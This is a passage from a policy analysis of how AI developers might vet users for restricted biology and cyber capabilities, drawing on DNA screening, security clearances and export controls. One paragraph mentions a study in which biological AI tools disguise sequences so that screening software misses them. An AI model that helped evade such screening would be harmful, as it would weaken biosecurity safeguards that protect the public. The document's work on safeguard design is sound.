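US screening rules have relied mainly on conditions attached to federal research funding. A 2024 federal framework set out how providers should screen orders and verify customers, and it required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that complied. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. *Know Your Scientist* notes that the administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, called for mandatory screening, enforcement tied to research funding, and data sharing among providers. Funding conditions give companies a strong commercial reason to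 screen, but they don't directly bind a privately funded buyer who finds a provider that doesn't screen.

The NTI framework adapts these checks to AI tools trained on biological data. It has four risk levels, and the requirements depend on whether the user downloads the model or only sends it requests through a service the developer runs.

| Risk level and example | To download the model | To use it through a hosted service |
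|---|---|---|
| 1, very low: predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low: a general protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium: designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high: trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

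Hosted access has looser requirements because the developer can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards and pass it on.

An "identifiable, legitimate" user has a working e-mail address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To show a reason for using the tool, the user also needs stronger proof of identity, such as a government ID or a video call, and evidence that they belong to the scientific community. Publications, conference talks or an ORCID (a researcher's personal identification number) can help. At the strictest level, the developer examines the project itself, perhaps by reading the grant documents or calling a colleague who knows the plans.

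Carter and Butchello treat an affiliation as evidence about the user, whereas in *Know Your Scientist* the institution controls whether the researcher can apply. Under the NTI framework, an independent researcher with publications and membership in a scientific group could in principle use even a level 4 tool through a hosted service. The postdoctoral virologist from the earlier example could probably qualify without waiting for the university to act, unlike in OpenAI's program.

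NTI's checks are lighter than those of DNA companies, even at level 4, because an AI tool supplies information and not physical material. The checks are based on interviews with developers and other experts and on a September 2025 workshop, so they reflect informed opinion about what is workable, not measurements of whom they catch. Several interviewees worried that tests of legitimacy favor well-resourced institutions, and the framework allows for a "reasonable explanation" when the usual evidence is missing. The framework covers specialized biology tools, not general models such as Claude or GPT, so applying it to those models would go beyond its scope.

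### Controlling the training data

Another proposal would restrict some of the data from which models learn. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. Nearly all biological data would be BDL-0 and stay open. BDL-1 covers genetic and structural data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. BDL-2 covers data on properties such as how viruses cross from animals to people. BDL-3 includes measurements of how easily human viruses spread or evade immunity. BDL-4 covers data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at escaping immunity than known natural strains.

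The idea has some experimental support. ESM3, a protein model, did worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2, a genome model trained without the viruses that infect eukaryotes, performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. After researchers trained it further on human-infecting viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach generalizes well, restricting the laboratory measurements in the higher levels would achieve less than they hope.

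For the most sensitive data, they recommend trusted research environments, which are secure computing systems where approved users run their code on the data. The data stays inside, and users can take out only outputs that pass a risk check. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. Such a system vets the person and the project, but it also controls where the work happens, so it depends less on an employer to supervise well.

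The proposal would apply to newly created data, and officials would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a major outbreak. It cannot remove what existing models have already learned, but it could make future models less dangerous to release, so developers would have to vet users for fewer capabilities.

### Does harmful biology need a laboratory?

Arguments for relying on institutions often start with the need for laboratory work. A pathogen design does no physical harm until someone makes the pathogen, and *Know Your Scientist* argues that most design tools are of little practical use without laboratory tests. Those tests require an institution or a formal collaboration, so requiring users to have one should place little burden on legitimate researchers.

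This argument is convincing for someone like the virologist, who has to grow viruses, but it is less convincing as a general rule and is getting weaker. Anthropic argues that cheaper DNA synthesis, standardized reagent kits and easy access to ordinary equipment are making materials less of a bottleneck. A person with enough money and patience can get some of the materials and equipment that used to require an employer, although growing a dangerous virus safely is still much harder than copying a piece of DNA.

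If an attacker needed an institution's laboratory to make a weapon, outsiders would already be unable to make one, and blocking their access to AI advice would add little. The people most able to turn that advice into a weapon would be insiders with approved access and good equipment. The FBI concluded, for example, that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Institutional vetting helps most when laboratory work is hard enough that expert advice matters, but materials are easy enough to get that an outsider could use the advice.

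The argument applies least to work done only on a computer. Someone could design a harmful sequence at home and send it to a person with a laboratory, or order the DNA from a country with weaker rules. *Know Your Scientist* itself gives this as a reason not to rely on DNA companies alone. AI may also weaken the checks those companies perform. Carter and Butchello describe a study in which Microsoft and the biosecurity organization IBBIS examined whether biological AI tools could disguise sequences from screening software. The researchers put some of their data and tools under tiered access because others could use them to evade screening.

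Plenty of legitimate biology work also requires only a computer. A computational biologist who analyzes public genomes needs a computer and some skill, and may be between jobs or working independently. An institution provides this person with a salary, colleagues and a legal department, but not containment or specialized equipment. Some of these benefits may be good reasons for a developer to trust the person more, but they are unrelated to whether biology requires a laboratory.

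### What oversight committees can judge

*Know Your Scientist* says that many research institutions maintain biosafety committees or similar bodies, whose job is to question risky experiments. The obligation to have one often comes with public funding, so a privately funded start-up that designs proteins on rented servers and sends the laboratory work to a contractor may have no committee.

OpenAI's published conditions for GPT-Rosalind do not name a committee. Their examples of governance are a process for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse and a person accountable for safety. These are useful for an AI program, probably more so than a committee that meets once a month to review laboratory protocols. They are evidence of a well-run organization, but a software company could have all three without employing anyone who understands the biology.

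Even a good biosafety committee would be unused to overseeing conversations with an AI model. It normally reviews a planned experiment, with a named organism, a set of procedures and a level of containment. A researcher who talks to a model for an afternoon has no such plan and may move from a vaccine question to something much more sensitive. The committee would not see the conversation unless the institution had built a way to record it. *Know Your Scientist* accepts that institutions have limited visibility into how people use the models and assigns the monitoring to the developer, which can see the prompts but knows less about the researcher.

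A committee can do more before access begins. It can confirm that a project exists, that the researcher works on it and that it plausibly requires help with a restricted subject. The NTI framework includes a similar check at its strictest level, where the developer contacts another person who knows the researcher's plans. A head of department could confirm these things about as well as a committee, and perhaps better for computational projects.

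Clear rules would also help. Bloomfield and colleagues want technical documents that turn their data levels into objective categories. A committee could then decide whether a researcher may train a model on BDL-4 data, and it wouldn't need to predict everything the model might do. There is no comparable classification for conversations with a general-purpose model. Until there is one, an institution's approval is better evidence about the person and the project than about how the model will be used.

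### Why cyber programs admit individuals

In cybersecurity, as in biology, an employer can confirm someone's identity, supervise the work and pay for damage. Both developers still let individuals into the lowest cyber tier to reach defenders who have no employer backing them.

*Know Your Scientist* argues that there are few such people in biology, because an unaffiliated person outside cutting-edge research has little reason to use tools that can design agents with pandemic potential. This is plausible for those tools, but it is a weaker reason to exclude the same person from everything the developers block, which at Anthropic has included toxicology and molecular design.

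Reviewers could examine a biologist's papers, conference talks and ORCID, just as they could examine a security researcher's bug-bounty profile and the flaws credited to them. A lack of evidence about individual biologists therefore does not explain why access programs treat the two fields differently.

The harm a mistake could cause probably explains more. Software companies can often patch a flaw soon after they learn of it, even if many customers are slow to install the fix, but nobody can recall a virus that has started to spread. A developer that fears such a catastrophe will wrongly reject more scientists in order to approve fewer attackers. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but not necessarily evidence from an institution, since a developer could ask an individual for an ID, references and a detailed project plan.

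The two fields also differ less than they seem to, because individuals cannot apply for the upper cyber tiers either. The difference is that biology has no published lower tier for individuals, and one would be difficult to design for virology. Cyber programs can at least try to separate checking a flaw from building an attack, but in live-vaccine research the dangerous step is part of the ordinary work. Computational biology might be an easier place to start, because a developer could let verified individuals analyze existing genomes while still blocking the design of new viral variants.

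## Vetting the person: security clearances

Security clearances are the best-known precedent for approving individuals. A clearance is the US government's decision that a named person is eligible to see classified information. The government checks each person itself, whereas biology programs depend on institutions to vouch for researchers.

### The case for approving individuals

The argument rests on three premises:

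1. A person commits the misuse. Someone has to decide to turn an exploit against a victim, even at a company with excellent security certificates.
2. Warning signs attach to people. Arrests, debts and past lies show up in one person's record, and a company's registration documents reveal nothing about them.
3. A personal credential can follow its holder between employers. A tester who changed jobs would not have to start again, and a ban would still apply at the next company.

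If all three hold, a developer should check each user, whoever employs them.

A person who passes vetting may still be carrying out someone else's plan. An intelligence service or a criminal company can hire people with clean records, who would pass individual checks. An honest tester can attack a system they shouldn't because their firm never got the client's permission. And when a company's software calls a model thousands of times a day, no particular employee is behind most of the requests. Checking people still gives investigators someone to question, but it misses problems with the organization.

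When misuse is rare, warning signs also point to far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 would misuse a capability, and a background check flags 90% of such people and 2% of everyone else. Among 10,000 applicants, it would flag about 200 harmless people and probably the one dangerous person. The developer would have to reject them all or investigate each one.

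Someone also has to act on warning signs. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) reports an inspector general's finding about the US immigration service. The Department of Homeland Security disputed the finding, saying it was "simply incorrect" to suggest that the employees had spent years in national security positions without appropriate vetting.

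If a developer wrongly grants someone a credential that transfers easily, every later employer inherits the error. The US government limits this problem by making only part of a clearance transferable.

### How a clearance works

People cannot apply for a clearance themselves. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *FAQs* explain that a contractor must sponsor them, first deciding that an employee's job requires classified information and then submitting the request. The federal regulations for contractors in the eCFR also let a company sponsor someone it has not yet hired, provided that both sides have committed in writing and the job will start within 45 days of approval. A company may sponsor only as many people as its work requires, and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees".

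The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, which covers relatives, activities abroad and every job in the past 10 years. The employer's security officer checks that the form is complete but may not use the answers for any other purpose. Investigators examine fingerprints, police records and credit history, and interview people where necessary. For Top Secret, the highest of the three levels, they investigate more thoroughly and also check the applicant's spouse or partner.

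Government adjudicators weigh the results of the investigation under 13 guidelines on subjects such as criminal conduct, drug use, debt, foreign influence and misuse of computers. They consider the whole record, favorable and unfavorable. The employer cannot grant, deny or revoke a clearance. If nothing adverse has turned up, the government can grant temporary eligibility before the investigation ends, normally for no more than a year.

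To read a particular classified file, a person with a full clearance must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their task requires the information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on a submarine project has no right to read about a satellite project. For contractors' staff, the employer must establish the need.

The government keeps checking people after it approves them. It used to reinvestigate them periodically, but DCSA stopped offering nearly all periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. Continuous vetting has replaced them, using automated record checks that raise an alert when something new appears, such as an arrest. Cleared people must also update their questionnaire every five years.

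The alerts have created their own backlog. Between April and June 2026, the number of alert cases waiting for further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of reforming federal vetting. Contractors have complained about how alerts are handled, and Jamison (2026) reported in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* that DCSA was gathering more information on how it manages and resolves them.

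When a cleared person changes jobs, the government normally relies on the earlier investigation and decision unless it learns of significant new problems, a practice called reciprocity. Within the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now known, DCSA takes up to two days to authorize such a transfer. Eligibility moves with the person, but the new employer has to establish the need to know again. A break in employment can end eligibility, in which case the person needs a new decision.

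A contractor's employee can challenge a denial before an administrative judge, cross-examine witnesses, and then appeal to a board whose decision is final. After a year, the person can reapply through an employer, with documents showing that the reason for the denial no longer applies. Nobody can appeal the withdrawal of temporary eligibility.

### How many people, and how long they wait

In October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, but only 2,949,756 had it, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). The others had passed the checks but did not need classified information for their work at the time.

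DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025) reports about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025. This newer count probably includes some people without clearances. DCSA made about 722,800 vetting decisions that year, and it handles 85% of the government's clearance decisions.

The government reveals much less about how many people it turns down. ODNI's report includes charts of denials and revocations only for the intelligence agencies, and the public version blacks out the percentages, so outsiders cannot tell from it how selective the process is.

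Waiting times are easier to find. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported these 2026 figures for contractors' employees seeking their first clearance:

| Level | Starting the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

More than half of the wait comes after the investigation, in the adjudication stage.

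Government-wide averages are lower, partly because they leave out the slowest 10% of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts the full process in early 2026 at 148 days for high-risk positions, which include those requiring Top Secret clearance, and 85 days for moderate-risk ones. The targets are 75 and 40 days.

The data on vetting times may not be very reliable. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a job board, cites a December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal auditor, that found 86% of agencies' data inaccurate. GAO has also found that average times for first Top Secret clearances increased between fiscal 2022 and 2025.

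About 80% of new workers can start before the full process is finished, after a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks, though only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. In spring 2026 these decisions took 24 days on average for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones. Starting work does not by itself give someone access to secrets, but the government evidently considers a quick partial check good enough for many purposes.

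### The employer needs a clearance too

DCSA's *FAQS* on its adjudication service describe the requirement for a security clearance as "job-based, not individually based", and add that cleared people cannot nominate someone else for one.

Private companies that do classified work fall under the National Industrial Security Program, and each needs its own approval, usually called a facility clearance. A company cannot apply for this itself either. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for work that a government legitimately needs. The company must be based in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct, and not be under foreign control that the government considers too risky. An employee gets no access to classified information until the government has approved both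 the employee and the company. DCSA aims to finish vetting 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork, far less time than it needs to vet a person.

The eCFR's *Procedures* also require the company to name the people responsible for security. A senior management official is accountable for the facility and cannot delegate that accountability. A facility security officer directs the protective measures, and another official runs a program to gather and report signs of insider threats. One employee may fill more than one of these posts, but everyone who holds one needs a clearance at the company's level. The company must inspect itself at least once a year, and the senior official must certify to the government in writing that it has done so. The government can also conduct unannounced reviews.

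Under the eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, both companies and cleared staff must report events that may affect someone's eligibility or point to an insider threat. Some of the government's evidence about individuals therefore comes from their workplace, where a colleague may notice a change in behavior long before it appears in any database.

The lone bug hunter from the earlier example could not get a clearance without a sponsor. The freelancer would do better under the clearance system than under Anthropic's rules, because it treats a consultant as an employee of the hiring company. The security-testing firm could therefore sponsor the freelancer if it had a facility clearance and a classified contract, but the freelancer would generally have to use classified material on the firm's premises.

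For contractors, the government judges the person, and the employer judges which information that person needs. Anthropic's Red Team Access nearly reverses this. Anthropic assesses the organization's work, while the employer runs the background checks and picks the users. An employer is well placed to know who needs a tool for which project, but it is a less reliable judge of its own staff's trustworthiness, especially when rejecting a skilled tester would delay a contract.

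### USIS, a test of delegated checks

The government also pays outside companies to investigate applicants. One of them, US Investigations Services (USIS), began as part of the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and became a private company in 1996. By 2014 contractors performed 70% of background investigations, and USIS did almost half of those.

USIS had to investigate each person and review the finished file for quality before sending it to OPM. It received 90% of its fee when it submitted the file, before anyone at OPM had examined it, and the rest when the case closed, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014).

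The Justice Department alleged that from at least March 2008 to September 2012, USIS skipped many of the quality reviews to increase its revenue. Employees called this "dumping". The government put the total at 665,000 or more files, about 40% of the company's investigations in that period. Blake Percival, a former USIS director who sued on the government's behalf, alleged that some files involved no investigation. He said the company fired him in 2011 for refusing to take part.

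In April 2011, OPM wrote to USIS that four employees had released 13,113 reports in a single week. USIS blamed a gap in OPM's systems, and according to the government, the dumping continued for more than a year afterward. USIS also had a second contract to help OPM process and close cases. The Justice Department alleged that employees on the two contracts colluded to work out which types of cases OPM was likely to review, so that USIS could avoid dumping those.

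The case became a political issue after a subcontractor's employee whom USIS had investigated killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. USIS lost its OPM contracts the next year and filed for bankruptcy along with its parent company in February 2015. The two companies settled the lawsuit by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them, and no court determined whether USIS was liable.

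Investigations that skipped the review were not necessarily bad. OPM later sampled 1,100 of 103,369 files that USIS had allegedly dumped under one contract and then closed under the other. It judged that 90.7% were complete or had a proper explanation for any gaps, 6.1% were incomplete but usable, and 3.2% had more serious gaps.

OPM's inspector general thought OPM's quality assessment was too generous. McFarland (2015), in *Results of the OIG's Special Review of OPM's Quality Assessment*, re-examined 120 of the files and disputed 21 that OPM had accepted. Five of the 21 lacked a required police or employment record, which OPM conceded. McFarland had deliberately added 10 files that OPM had already marked as incomplete, so the 18% dispute rate in this small sample probably overstates the problem. Most of the files seem to have met the standard, but the agencies that relied on them could not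 tell which ones. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Review of Questionable Background Investigations* (2018) appeared more than five years after the alleged dumping ended.

An AI developer that relies on employers' background checks has less protection than OPM had. OPM held a file on each person and could later check a sample of those files, while Anthropic has only a company's assurance. An employer that wants access has a reason to do incomplete checks, as USIS did when it wanted to be paid. The developer could inexpensively improve its protection by choosing a few approved users at random each year and asking the company that screened them to confirm the date and type of check. It would not have to see anyone's private records.

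### What an AI developer could copy

A developer cannot search police and intelligence files the way a government can. It can confirm an ID, consult public sanctions lists and, where the law allows, buy a commercial background check. These checks would address only part of what the 13 guidelines cover. Anthropic already reviews applicants for its top cyber tier with the US government, which could in principle check named users too. Government checks would be hard to extend to thousands of people, many of whom live abroad and might object.

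Clearances also depend heavily on citizenship. A foreigner can receive a limited authorization only in rare cases, when the government urgently needs an unusual skill and no suitable citizen is readily available. This authorization does not cover Top Secret information. AI developers, by contrast, serve customers around the world, and loyalty to Brazil does not make a Brazilian tester who protects a Brazilian bank more dangerous. A developer would therefore need different guidelines, probably focused on past conduct and misuse of computers.

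Developers also have to decide much faster than the government does. Anthropic aims to answer applicants for its lowest cyber tier in two days, while a contractor's employee waits more than six months for a first Secret clearance. The government's preliminary decisions are closer to what developers need, although they still take weeks. AI could shorten the wait. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. Faster analysis would help a developer less than it helps DCSA, because the developer has fewer records to analyze.

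The developer's main advantage is that it can log every use of the capability. In continuous vetting, officials look for trouble in someone's life, such as an arrest or an unpaid debt, and have to guess whether it makes the person a risk at work. If the developer's logs show an approved tester asking for help with stealing customer data, that is much stronger evidence of risk than an unpaid debt.

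However, logs have gaps. Some organizations are exempt from data retention, colleagues who share an account are hard to tell apart, and a user can take a model's answer and finish the job elsewhere. OPM's experience with USIS also suggests that spotting an anomaly achieves little if the agency accepts a weak explanation for it.

Need to know may be the easiest part of the clearance system to borrow. Anthropic's cyber tiers open a whole category of work to approved users. A stricter version would unlock exploit development only for the systems named in a testing contract, and only until that contract ended. This would suit penetration-testing firms, whose contracts already list the systems they may attack, but it would suit bug hunters much less, because they search many companies' software and may not know in advance which program is vulnerable.

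## Licensing the organization: export controls

A US export license permits a company to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a stated use. To decide on a license, the government usually examines two organizations and the transaction between them, rather than one person's record as it would for a security clearance. The organizations mostly decide which of their own people handle the item.

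### The case for approving organizations

An organization knows why its people want a capability. A manager at a testing firm can look up the client's contract and the systems and dates it covers, while an AI developer sees little more than a prompt. But unless the firm records its testers' sessions, it knows little about how they used the model.

Organizations also tend to have more to lose than individuals. A bank whose employee attacks a rival with a restricted model risks being sued and losing its customers' confidence and its own access to the model. A five-person company has much less to lose, because its owners can close it and register another. In a large company, the person tempted to misuse the model doesn't pay the fine, although economic theories of employer liability predict that a firm that has to pay will supervise its staff more carefully.

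Daily supervision is probably the most practical advantage of licensing the organization. An employer can, for example, cancel a login on the day somebody resigns. This assumes the employer wants to prevent misuse. At a front company, the supervisor may have ordered the misuse, and even an honest firm may be lenient with its most productive tester.

Approving organizations also cuts the number of reviews. If 1,000 organizations had 50 users each, a developer could examine 1,000 applicants instead of 50,000 and spend 50 times as long on each. But each mistaken approval would let in 50 people instead of one. There may also still be many applicants, given how many defenders both developers want to reach.

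These arguments are strong for an established business with a steady legitimate income but weak for a firm that opened last month. A developer that approves organizations still has to work out what kind of organization each applicant is, as export officials have done for decades.

### How an export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main US export control system for dual-use goods, software and technology. Its control list describes each restricted item in technical terms, such as the precision of a machine tool. Most exports don't need a license. Whether one is required depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the planned use.

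Some exports that would otherwise need a license qualify for a license exception, which BIS's *License Exceptions* defines as an authorization to export under stated conditions. The exporter generally decides for itself whether a sale meets those conditions, without applying for the exception, and is responsible if it decides wrongly.

When a license is necessary, the exporter normally applies for it, not the foreign customer. In the application, the exporter identifies the end user, meaning whoever will finally use the item, and explains what they will do with it. Commerce consults the Departments of State, Energy and War, and officials may visit the end user before they decide or after the goods arrive. One of their main worries is diversion, in which an item goes to an approved buyer and ends up with someone else.

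Exporters also have to check their customers against government lists. They generally need a license to supply controlled items to the companies, institutions and people on the Entity List. The Denied Persons List names those who have lost their export privileges, often after a violation. Newcomers are on neither list, so exporters must also watch for signs that the stated use is false. BIS's guidance gives the example of a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers.

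BIS encourages companies to set up an internal compliance program, with a responsible senior manager, staff training, regular audits and a way to report mistakes. The program is voluntary for most exporters, but a good one can reduce a later penalty. Exporters must keep records, generally for five years, and officials can demand to see them.

A company that breaks the rules by accident can still face a civil penalty of more than $300,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. For willful violations, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which might hurt it more than the fine.

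In an AI access program, the developer acts as both exporter and licensing office. It judges the customer and, outside Anthropic's top cyber tier, usually grants permission alone, although it has a commercial interest in saying yes.

### Standing approval for trusted buyers

Reviewing every sale to a regular customer takes time, so under the Validated End-User program, BIS approves a foreign organization in advance and publishes its name. BIS's *Validated End-User Program* explains that any exporter may then ship the organization its listed items without an individual license.

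According to BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs*, the approval covers only named items and facilities, and some items are approved for only some of an organization's sites. The organization may use the items only for civil purposes. The approval excludes items that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

A committee from Commerce and the other departments that review licenses must agree unanimously to approve an organization or add an item. Removing either takes only a majority, according to CustomsMobile's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*. A rejected candidate is no worse off, because BIS can still approve individual licenses for it. An AI developer could easily copy the voting rule by requiring several reviewers to agree to grant access to its most dangerous capabilities, but fewer to revoke it.

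In 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened the program to data centers in certain countries. A year later, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* ended the approvals of chip factories run by Samsung and SK Hynix, among others. An organization that has met every condition can therefore still lose its standing approval because the government changes its policy toward a country.

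Validated status belongs to the buyer, so every exporter can rely on it. AI developers approve organizations separately, so a testing firm that OpenAI has approved must still apply to Anthropic. A shared list of approved organizations would save the firm work, but one mistaken approval would then give an organization access to several developers' models.

### When a license depends on one employee

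Sharing technology inside the United States can also count as an export. BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens.

Suppose a US company wants to show controlled source code to two engineers who grew up in China. The first has become a US citizen and can see it without a license. The second has a work visa, so the company needs a license if sending the code to China would require one. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so if the second engineer had since become a Canadian citizen, the rules for Canada would apply.

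The company holds the license, but the license concerns a particular employee. Under BIS's standard conditions, the company must set up procedures that limit what the employee can access, and its export-control managers must make sure the employee complies. A company that sponsors certain work visas must also tell the immigration authorities whether it needs a license, according to JD Supra's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications*.

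A system built around organizations therefore also checks some individuals, mainly by nationality. The deemed-export rule would not apply to an American colleague, even one who posed a greater risk.

### The conviction of John Reece Roth

John Reece Roth was a professor at the University of Tennessee and a consultant on a US Air Force project to use plasma technology to control drones in flight. The project came under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers military items and is separate from BIS's rules. The Act also restricts what people can share with foreign colleagues.

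According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that export controls applied. He wanted a Chinese graduate student, Xin Dai, to work on the project, but the company in charge, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, objected. They agreed that Dai would work at the university without the controlled data, but Dai eventually gained access to the project's weekly reports.

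The university's export-control officer became involved only when Roth wanted to replace Dai with an Iranian student. The officer told Roth that the data was controlled and warned him not to take anything from that phase of the project abroad. Dai then left the project. In May 2006 Roth flew to China with a paper report, a flash drive and a laptop containing project files, and had Dai send him another paper through a Chinese professor's e-mail address.

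A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, 15 export violations and wire fraud, and he received 48 months in prison. The fraud charge was for depriving the university of his honest services, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. That made the university a victim in the case. Prosecutors did charge the company.

Roth appealed, arguing that prosecutors had to prove he knew the items were on the government's list of military goods. The court disagreed and held that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. It found the evidence against him sufficient, citing the university's warnings.

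The university's controls did not stop Roth, partly because the officer depended on staff to report what they were doing. But a personal warning by e-mail and phone made it much harder for him to plead ignorance. An AI developer could achieve some of this by having every user, as well as the administrator who applies for the company, accept the limits in their own name. A developer can only threaten to cut off access or sue, though, and Roth ignored his university even though he risked prison.

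### License Exception ACE

The closest legal parallel to trusted cyber access is the license exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). BIS introduced it in 2021 along with new controls on hacking and surveillance tools, then revised it in *Information Security Controls* (2022) after public comments. The controls cover systems that command or deliver intrusion software, technology for developing such software, and equipment for monitoring internet traffic.

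Whether ACE applies depends on where the recipient is and what kind of body it is. The table simplifies the August 2026 text in the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the tightest US restrictions, such as Iran or Cuba | No |
| A government user in a wider group of countries of concern | No, except for some cooperation with police, courts and cyber response teams in a few partners, such as Israel and Taiwan |
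| A private user in a country such as China or Russia | Only for certain businesses, vulnerability disclosure, incident response and deemed exports |
| Anyone else | Yes |

The "certain businesses" are financial firms, insurers, civilian medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies. An American company could therefore use ACE to send a penetration-testing tool to a bank in Shanghai, but not to a private security firm there. BIS uses the type of business as a clue to how the recipient will use the tool. The concession does not cover internet-surveillance equipment.

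BIS defines government users broadly to include state research institutes, as well as utilities or transport operators in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. Individuals acting for a government body also count, so an independent tester would become a government user by taking a contract from a foreign ministry. Anthropic has a similar concern about applicants that mainly serve military or intelligence customers.

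A note in the control list exempts know-how that people exchange for incident response or vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to people who can help fix it. ACE also lets people send controlled tools for those purposes to private users in countries such as China, though not to anyone in Iran or Cuba. A bug hunter in Chicago, with or without an employer, generally needs no license to send a Chinese software company technical details of how to exploit its product.

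Anthropic's limit on exploit development for individuals is stricter than ACE. A developer could follow ACE in letting individuals build limited proof-of-concept code for vulnerability disclosure. The developer would not automatically know whether a user had sent a report, but it could ask for a copy or a CVE number and withdraw permission from users who never provided one.

ACE also removes most of the nationality test for employees inside the United States. A company can share the controlled tools with a Chinese citizen on its staff who isn't acting for a government, but not with an Iranian or Cuban national. So in the area of export law most like trusted cyber access, BIS has decided that checking each foreign employee is usually unnecessary.

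Whoever the recipient is, ACE does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission. AI developers also require testers to have the owner's permission. An exporter may never learn how a tool is used after it ships, but a developer that keeps prompts may see a user attack a system without permission. The developer would then have reason to know how the user would use further access.

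DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) criticized the original version of ACE as "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. The current text still requires an exporter to know the recipient's location, ownership, line of business and purpose. A large company can pay lawyers to work this out, but a lone researcher may decide not to send the tool.

### Export controls and hosted models

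In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models that people use over the internet. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

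Commerce had previously used such letters mainly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone.

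Two weeks later, Commerce dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organizations "and their foreign national employees", according to a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nordqvist's *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions expected to get access, but the government had not publicly explained how it chose them. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

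Anthropic could follow a rule that approved organizations instead of sorting people by nationality, because it knows which company owns an account but often doesn't know a user's nationality. The rule also meant trusting those companies with employees the government had not individually checked. The arrangement lasted only four days, too short to show whether that trust was justified.

A lasting nationality rule would also have burdened customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies might have to control indirect access through internal tools and automated agents. A foreign employee could use an ordinary sales program without knowing it sent requests to a restricted model.

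It is also unsettled whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users never receive the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information necessary to develop restricted cyberattack software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

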